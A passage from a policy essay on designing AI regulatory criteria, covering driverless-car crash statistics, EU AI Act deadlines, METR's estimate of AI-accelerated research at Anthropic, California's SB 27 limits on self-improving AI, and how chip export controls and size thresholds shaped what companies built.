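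Less severe crashes are more common, so we can get an answer from them much sooner. The table uses the same formula with the human crash rates that Waymo calculates for the places where it operates. The last column is based on Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million additional miles between the end of March and the end of June.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time at Waymo's recent pace |
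|---|---|---|---|
| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Crash with any injury | 3.91 | 770,000 | 1 to 2 days |

A fleet that has a few such crashes needs more miles than this, but not many more if its crash rate is as low as Waymo's.

The difference matters most when the software changes. If each major update restarts the mile count and the company releases one every six months, each version will drive about 100 million miles, too few to complete the test for deaths. Each could complete the test for serious injuries within its first few months. Waymo combines the miles of all its software and hardware versions, since separating them would leave too little data for firm conclusions, and uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the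 programme as a whole, but the good record of earlier versions could mask a bad update for a while. A regulator could require separate injury figures for each major version, and count the older miles only if the maker can show that the change doesn't affect them.

Human crash rates also vary a lot from place to place. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets in San Francisco and 2.42 in Los Angeles. A driverless car with a rate of 3 would do better than human drivers in San Francisco but worse than those in Los Angeles. The British draft deals with this by requiring comparisons with similar places and with drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This standard is sensible but hard to calculate because, as Waymo points out, nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover.

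Waymo's record also comes only from urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). A criterion that counts injuries does at least cover the whole vehicle. When Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a front wheel came off.

### Whether the human standard should rise

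A company's self-driving cars could be safer than human drivers and still be far less safe than the best self-driving cars. Waymo's cars have 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. A new company whose cars had two per million miles would have about half the human rate but almost three times Waymo's. Its cars would make the roads safer if they replaced human drivers, but more people would get hurt if they replaced Waymo's.

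Some respondents to the British government's earlier call for evidence thought the careful and competent standard too low for machines that never get tired. The department cites a DG Cities survey which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. It kept the lower one, arguing that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that going beyond the UN rules would delay cars that save lives. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more injuries than waiting years for much better ones.

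This is a strong argument against a high standard at the start. It gets weaker as driverless cars become common, because a newcomer's cars then replace other machines more often than people. Tying the standard to the best fleet on the road would go too far, since the leading company could shut out its rivals by improving. It would be better to let companies in at the human level and raise the level for new vehicles in announced steps, once several makers have exceeded it. The British Act allows this, because its wording is "equivalent to, or higher than" and the government can revise the principles without a new Act. Unlike a relative compute threshold, which stops covering older models that may still be dangerous, a safety standard that rises with the technology only gets stricter.

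### The European timetable

Under the amended EU AI Act, the duties for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act lists cars and aircraft separately, in Section B of Annex I, and the EU is to write AI requirements for them into vehicle and aviation law.

Makers of medical devices may not know their exact duties under the EU AI Act until the day those duties begin, 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission has until then to clarify how it will resolve overlaps between the Act and product safety laws.

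The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. The AI must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or be able to endanger people if it fails. Software that detects a person caught in a lift's doors would qualify, but software that only makes the lift's journeys more efficient usually would not. The test depends on what the AI does in the product, so it won't become obsolete when the algorithm changes.

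A stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act does not count a change as substantial if the maker planned for it in the original assessment, which is close to the FDA's approach. However, the rule for older systems gives makers a reason to avoid large improvements, including ones that would make the system safer.

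### What carries over to general-purpose models

Human performance can serve as a pass mark for driving, because a car that drives better than a careful person is safer. It can't serve as one for abilities that make a model more dangerous as they improve, such as finding software flaws. For those abilities, the performance of a careful expert can mark the point where extra duties begin.

Counting uneventful use helps measure the risk of accidents but helps very little with misuse. The miles formula assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, and the equivalent assumption is roughly true for a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. About 3 million conversations without dangerous medical advice would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, and a service with 7 billion conversations a week has that many in under five minutes. But the mistakes are hard to recognise,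 because a bad answer leaves no wreck or police report. In cases of misuse, an attacker deliberately searches for the one request that works, so billions of harmless conversations reveal little about what the attacker will find.

Safety management and in-service monitoring transfer more easily, because neither requires a fixed purpose. A regulator could audit how a frontier developer looks for hazards, and require it to report serious events and revise its safety case in response. However, monitoring works only for models that the developer runs itself.

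Change plans could work for small updates, such as fine-tuning a model, giving it more time to reason or connecting it to new tools. A developer might state the planned changes in advance and list the capability tests it will repeat after each one. If a dangerous ability rose beyond an agreed limit, the model would need a new assessment. New generations of models are too unpredictable for such plans. For example, nobody could have written a useful plan for the jump in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

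Product rules apply most directly when a company uses a general-purpose model to build a product with a fixed purpose, such as an agent that drafts radiology reports. The company can then define the task, the conditions and an acceptable error rate. But it usually doesn't control the underlying model, and if the model's developer replaces it, the tests that the regulator relied on no longer cover the product in use. The company would need a contract that requires the developer to keep the old version available until the company has tested the new one.

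## Setting criteria for AI that speeds up AI research

A drafter judges how long a compute threshold will last by estimating the rate of algorithmic progress once and assuming it stays roughly steady. When AI systems do part of the research behind that progress, each improvement can bring the next one sooner, so the rate can rise. A threshold meant to last two years may then fail within months, and a regulator may notice late because the research happens inside AI companies.

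Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable. But a rule that took effect only then would be too late to slow progress toward it, so drafters need a criterion that applies while people still direct the research.

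### The feedback loop and what may limit it

AI researchers choose ideas, design and run experiments to test them, and analyse the results. A better model can do more of this work, which helps researchers find better methods sooner, and those methods produce a better model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much help researchers would need to increase the overall pace of research by a given amount.

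Cotra, who works at METR, attributes progress in capability to both more training compute and more efficient methods. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. To double the overall pace while compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is

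R = k × √(L × E)

where L is research labour, E is compute for experiments and k is a constant. Tripling R with the same E takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the real figure at around ten, with a lot of uncertainty, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. So AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace at which models improve.

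A shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress more than this formula implies. In the formula, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but in practice, testing a good idea may have to wait until a cluster is free. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect these bottlenecks to dampen the acceleration, though they still think some speed-up is plausible.

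Research judgement is another possible limit. Most tests of AI research ability cover software engineering, and few cover the choice of which idea to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two ideas is easier than setting a laboratory's direction, but the result suggests that research judgement may not stay exclusive to humans for long.

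Steps that people still do by hand also limit the gain. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a LessWrong post that such a figure need not mean an equal gain in research, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis. If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, engineers could make good use of at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that either coding used to take far more than half the work, extra code can replace some of the other steps, or much of the new code adds little.

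### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence so far on how fast AI research moves when AI helps do it. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

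The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

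That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

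The unreleased models affected the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. A regulator who sees only released products would have the same difficulty.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

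Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence for this. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

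If METR is roughly right, the effect on a compute threshold could be large. The table assumes that better methods and more compute each contributed half of earlier progress, that the compute needed for a capability used to fall tenfold a year, and that growth in training compute does not change.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of improvement in methods | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to close a tenfold gap |
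|---|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | 10-fold | 12 months |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 40-fold | 7.5 months |
| 2 times | 3 times | 1,000-fold | 4 months |
| 3 times | 5 times | 100,000-fold | 2.4 months |

The pace in the last two rows is hard to believe for a whole year, but it would open a tenfold gap in only a few months. Those figures also apply one company's benchmark results to everyone, and the tenfold starting rate may already include some of the recent acceleration. Even so, in the 1.3-fold row the threshold expires more than four months sooner.

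### Acceleration observed and acceleration expected

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met only if the company can "observe or expect" progress in capabilities at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the faster progress.

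In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it declared that it had met it. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed from current models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

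A duty can take effect much earlier if it is triggered by expected progress rather than measured progress. Suppose a company's pace of progress doubles on January 1, and the company measures its pace over the preceding twelve months. The measured pace will be only 1.5 times the old one by July 1, and won't double until the end of the year. A company that used its expected pace could act in January, or even earlier if it saw the change coming. When models improve this fast, several generations could appear during a year's delay.

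However, nobody can check an expectation against a result until later. Outsiders would need the company's internal forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions included forecasts. The company also decides how confident it must be before it "expects" something. One executive might consider a 30 percent chance of doubling enough, while another might wait for 90 percent.

Even the observed pace can be presented in different ways. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible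 that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold. The measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that treats them differently invites argument over the second decimal place.

A statute could keep the early trigger and make it easier to check by requiring developers to file a forecast with a regulator every quarter, giving the probability that progress will exceed a stated pace within six months. Duties would begin when that probability reached a threshold written into the law, say 25 percent. The regulator could later compare each forecast with what happened, and a developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would have to use an outside forecaster. The law would also have to specify the baseline period, because a slow baseline makes the same progress look like a larger acceleration.

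### California's proposed cap and waiting period

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced several bills on this problem, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) identifies the moratorium bill as SB 11 and explains that AB 1 would lower the state's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow the research directly.

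*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. SB 27 applies to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill's two main limits would begin on April 1, 2027.

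The first caps the share of a developer's compute that may go to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a waiting period that starts when the developer last changes the weights (the trained internal numbers) of a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP. During this period, the developer may train and test the model, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security work. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the developer's architectures or training methods.

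SB 27 does not yet give the percentage for the cap or the length of the waiting period. It also leaves blank the share of global revenue that sets the largest fines, which would otherwise be $1 million per violation per day. Without these numbers, nobody can say whether the bill would barely affect research or stop much of it.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter, far more often than a legislature could.

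A cap on compute would slow research as soon as it took effect, while a waiting period would matter more once AI could build new models quickly. In Cotra's formula, halving the compute for experiments cuts the rate of discovery by about 29 percent. If AI agents do nearly all the research labour, the same cap can halve that labour too, and the rate falls by half. A three-month waiting period slows research little when each generation of models takes a year to build. If AI could build a new generation in a month, the developer would still have to wait three months before using it to help build the next.

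### How the 10^25 exemption could empty the bill

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors. Their main objection is that both limits leave out models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They argue that algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough for a new model below that threshold to outperform the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would allow.

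The arithmetic supports them if the older model is not too large. Suppose the waiting period is six months and the best model the developer may use for research took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold a year, it falls threefold in six months, so a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match the old one. If the older model took 10^26 FLOP, matching it would require a hundredfold yearly fall. The first case is more realistic than it would have seemed a few months ago, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

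The exemption also means that only spending on research with models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company could drop out of the definition by moving work to smaller models. Entity-based criteria usually stay valid longer than compute thresholds, but this one contains a compute threshold and will become outdated just as quickly.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. The waiting period could instead cover any general-purpose model the developer uses to automate frontier research, whatever its size. Developers would still need an exception for simple tools, such as small programs that filter training data.

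### Counting a share of compute

A cap on compute needs an agreed way to count it. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose the method, which Lifland and colleagues consider unfair and open to manipulation. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second when they use less precise numbers. For example, if a company uses half its chips for research at the higher precision and half to serve customers at the lower one, research uses half the chips but accounts for only about a third of the operations. Chip-hours, weighted by each chip's standard performance, would be harder to manipulate.

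A cap on research's share of compute also limits research less as the company grows. If the cap cuts research from 60 percent of compute to 30 percent, the company returns to its old amount of research compute once its total compute doubles. At fourfold yearly growth, that takes six months. A company with many customers can also do more research under the cap than a rival with few, since serving customers adds to its total. Mowshowitz reports that the OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about caps set as a share of compute. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would avoid both problems, though it would need regular revision as chips and methods improve.

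Lifland and colleagues note that developers would not need independent checks of their compute reports until October 1, 2028, eighteen months after the cap starts, and that the regulator would have no power to audit them in the meantime. Companies may also resist such checks. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the exercise before METR reached any conclusion.

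### The case against limits

Slower AI research would delay benefits as well as dangers. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could free researchers' time for oversight and speed up work on defensive tools. They also note that AI systems leave logs that are easier to audit than human work. SB 27 allows safety work during the waiting period, but this work often overlaps with capability research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether the research counts as safety work.

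It is also unknown whether automation is helping safety research less than other AI research. Chan and colleagues suspect that it might be, because progress in safety is harder to measure, but they found little data. If safety research is speeding up just as much, a general slowdown would be less useful.

Others doubt that the acceleration will continue. METR's results concern tasks with clear answers, and the lower estimates allow only a modest change. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. If the pace settles at 1.3 times its old rate, California would have imposed a costly cap for a danger that better monitoring could have handled. Lifland and colleagues worry instead that recursive self-improvement could come in 2027, before the cap has had much effect.

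Research can also move to another company. SB 27 would let a startup use a large developer's newest model for AI research through the developer's regular service for customers, without a waiting period and without adding to the developer's research total. The developer could then get the results through a partnership or purchase. Counting research done on a covered developer's behalf would close part of this gap, but it would be hard to show that the developer had commissioned an independent startup's discovery.

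California has even less control over developers elsewhere. Barnett argues that a country that slows its own AI development risks falling behind rivals, so lasting restraint requires international verification. Inspectors could interview human researchers, but interviews would reveal much less once AI systems did most of the research. Lasting restraint is even harder for a single state, because companies could move staff and computers across state lines.

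These objections are weaker, though, if the delay is short. Lifland and colleagues hope for a delay of about a year at best, and a large company could not easily relocate much of its research in that time. Waiting for a national law also has a drawback, since Congress seems unable to agree on one, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. California's legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, less than three months before SB 27's limits are due to start.

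### What a regulator could measure

Staff surveys are easy to run and can detect change early, but they are a poor basis for a legal duty. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten for labour, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no".

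Progress on fixed tasks is closer to what the law is about, but as models improve, too few unsolved tasks remain to measure further progress. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, Understanding AI noted that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI research abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

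| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute used for research | How much the company is investing in research and in AI agents that do it | The company classifies its own work, and the share does not reveal what the research achieves | With access to usage logs and billing records |
| Staff surveys | Which tasks AI is speeding up, often before models improve | Answers are subjective and depend on the wording | By running the survey themselves |
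| Speed of progress on fixed tasks | Whether models are really improving faster | Tasks saturate, and a trend needs several models | By testing models, including unreleased ones |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast a compute threshold is losing its value | Totals are secret, and the cause of a gain is unclear | With access to training records |

Chan and colleagues recommend using such measures together and suggest that companies could report the most sensitive ones to governments confidentially. A share of compute is a workable legal limit because a developer can control it from day to day. However, it is a poor trigger, because a company can speed up its research without using a larger share. The speed of progress is a better trigger, provided the regulator can test unreleased models and adds harder tasks before models master the existing ones. Whenever the regulator adds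 tasks, it should also run several older models on them, so that it does not mistake the effect of the new tasks for a change in the speed of progress.

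## Predicting how a rule will change what gets built

The lifetime formula assumes that developers would build the same models with or without a compute threshold. But a rule that makes some designs expensive or impossible to sell gives companies a reason to build others. US limits on selling AI chips to China are the best-documented example.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports, restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which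 gives it a score of 4,992, and it could exchange data at exactly 600 GB/s.

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 chips for China by keeping the processing power but slowing the rate at which they exchanged data with other chips. That rate was 400 GB/s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and neither chip needed an export licence. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* notes that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

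The Bureau rewrote the test in October 2023. It dropped link speed and used the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and that score per square millimetre of chip. The second measure stops a maker from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips instead of a large one. Exporters also had to notify the government about some chips just below the limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) described the message to chip designers as "don't even bother", because the rules would catch up with them.

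Nvidia announced the H20 a month later. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have required notification. The H20 performs about 15 percent as many operations a second as the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but it reads from memory about 20 percent faster. Training depends mainly on arithmetic, while inference depends more on memory speed because a finished model has to fetch its parameters from memory for every piece of text it generates. The 2023 limit therefore led Nvidia to make a chip that was poor for training but good for inference, shortly before inference compute became a major source of new capability.

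| Date | US action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed at a score of 4,800 with a link of 600 GB/s | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits on TPP and density, whatever the link speed | H20, with less arithmetic and fast memory |
| Spring 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Nvidia began work on further chips for China |
| August 2025 | H20 sales approved in return for 15 percent of the proceeds | Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip |
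| December 2025 | H200 sales to China announced in return for a 25 percent fee, with case-by-case review from January 2026 | A White House adviser said China was rejecting the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence needed to supply data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned firms | Data centre operators began reviewing which customers share their machines |

The January 2026 rule was more permissive, but it was harder to design around. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It names as examples the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and AMD's MI325X. The limits seem to follow these existing products, since the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.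 The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China may not exceed half of American shipments, so a chip made specially for China does not qualify.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. Data centres already above that limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. The rule may already be affecting how companies lay out data centres.

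Companies have also avoided limits that apply to named firms. Huawei, which was on the US list of restricted companies, sold its phone business Honor in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams to it. The Bureau did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Computer export limits in the 1990s

The United States had made a similar series of revisions before, when it restricted exports of fast computers. It measured their performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The government then kept raising the limit.

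| Date announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995, effective January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, mostly in the last two and a half. Ordinary computers were getting faster, so each limit would soon have covered machines that shops sold by the thousand. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer that the US government classed as a weapon.

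Officials could correct this over-inclusion by raising the limit, but under-inclusion was harder to fix. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective because a buyer could link many unrestricted computers into a powerful cluster. Raising the limit did not prevent this. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

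Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a way to judge such limits in *Building on the Basics* (1995). A limit makes sense only if it is above the performance that is widely available and below the performance that dangerous uses require. Once widely available performance exceeds what dangerous uses require, no limit works, and a government has to control something else. The same test applies to compute thresholds. Once ordinary companies can afford the compute that a dangerous capability needs, no threshold can cover that capability without also covering those companies.

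### Whether the limits made Chinese developers more efficient

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and put the cost of the chip time at $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded from the low figure that American export limits had forced Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip.

Good evidence supports a narrow version of this claim. The H800's main handicap was its slow link, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a lot of work to compensate for it. DeepSeek assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to managing data traffic. It also limited how many machines each piece of text could be sent to and scheduled calculations to run while data was in transit. A developer with H100s had less need for these measures.

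The evidence that the limits caused DeepSeek's overall efficiency is much weaker. Much of V3's saving comes from using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, a technique that Google researchers had developed years before the limits. Companies that can buy any chip have also become much more efficient, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3's cost was roughly what the existing trend would predict. Amodei supports export controls, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the trend is real. V3 is also a poor test of the effects of scarcity, because DeepSeek could buy H800s legally for months.

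The controls probably affected which techniques DeepSeek worked on more than how hard it tried to save compute. It is also hard to say how much they encouraged China to make its own chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people blame the controls for that effort, but in 2014 China had already set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry.

Even the narrow effect matters for other criteria. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 3.7 × 10^10 active parameters × 1.48 × 10^13 tokens), a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek published its methods, so techniques it developed partly to cope with a chip limit can help any developer stay below a compute threshold.

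Efficient training also weakens the new limit on rented chips. V3's training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on DeepSeek's cluster. A Chinese company renting 760 similar chips, just within the limit, could do the same training in about five months. If the compute needed falls tenfold in a year, the company could then match V3 in about 15 days.

### Clustering just below a threshold

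Economists have measured how companies respond to laws that apply only above a certain size. In France, many labour laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees, which must, for example, set up a works council with wider powers and prepare a formal plan before large redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many manufacturing firms with 49 employees as with 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour, and cost the country 3.4 percent of GDP if wages could not adjust fully, or 0.7 percent if they could.

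Some of those firms may not have been as small as they claimed. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the staff numbers French firms reported in their accounts with payroll records, and found that much of the clustering was missing from the payroll records. Firms had understated their size instead of turning workers away. AI developers report their own training compute, so a regulator that finds many models just below a threshold should check the figures before concluding that developers trained smaller models.

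No one has shown that AI developers cluster in this way. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26 FLOP, but that is weak evidence of avoidance because the company is subject to California's law anyway and has asked for a lower threshold. Clustering would also be harder to detect among AI models. The French researchers had records of tens of thousands of firms, while only a few dozen models are near either compute threshold, and outsiders usually have to estimate the compute. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, which would hide any cluster.

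A developer planning a training run close to the threshold could get under it with little loss of capability. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and cuts it to just under 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, better methods make up for the cut in about 15 days, and if it falls threefold, in about a month. A company planning to use 10^27 FLOP would have to give up a year or two of progress to get under the same threshold. Drafters should therefore expect smaller developers to cluster just below the threshold when a single model determines whether the law applies to them, especially if the duties become more expensive.

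### One number in several laws

Legislators respond to earlier rules as well. The 10^26 threshold from the 2023 executive order appears in the three state laws and in federal proposals and rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security used it in January 2025 to decide which models' weights needed an export licence, and according to the Center for Data Innovation, it is also in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives. New York originally also required that training cost at least $100 million, but dropped that requirement when it adopted California's wording. The November 2026 chip rule removed the control on model weights, but the threshold remains in the state laws.

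Legislators in the three states copied only part of the order, leaving out its second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A small model built to design proteins could raise concerns that a general-purpose model of the same size would not.

Bommasani and colleagues encourage states to align their standards because a patchwork of definitions makes compliance more expensive. But a mistake in a shared definition affects every state that adopts it. A model that falls outside California's definition also falls outside those of New York and Illinois, and all three legislatures must act to correct the mistake. Had New York kept its own test, regulators could have compared the two. A state can get most of the benefit of alignment by copying another state's reporting forms and deadlines while setting its own threshold.

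### Copyright and immigration law

Laws on other subjects also affect AI development, often without any reference to safety. Copyright law, for example, has changed how developers obtain training data. According to the court record, Anthropic first downloaded millions of pirated books, and later bought millions of printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

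Few startups could afford either the scanning or the settlement. A company without a legal supply of books has more reason to train on another company's model outputs, and doing so makes its training compute harder to count.

Immigration law affects where people do skilled work. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Britta Glennon, 2024) examines American multinationals that were refused H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers. For each visa refused, they hired about 0.4 more people at their foreign offices, particularly in China, India and Canada. The study used visa lotteries and a sudden cut in the number of visas, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than most claims about AI policy. But it covers skilled work in general, and AI laboratories may behave differently. If AI research moves abroad in the same way, a state safety regulator will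 have less access to the people and records it needs.

### When governments leave a gap

A decision not to act can also change what companies do. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The rule on rented chips came 18 months later.

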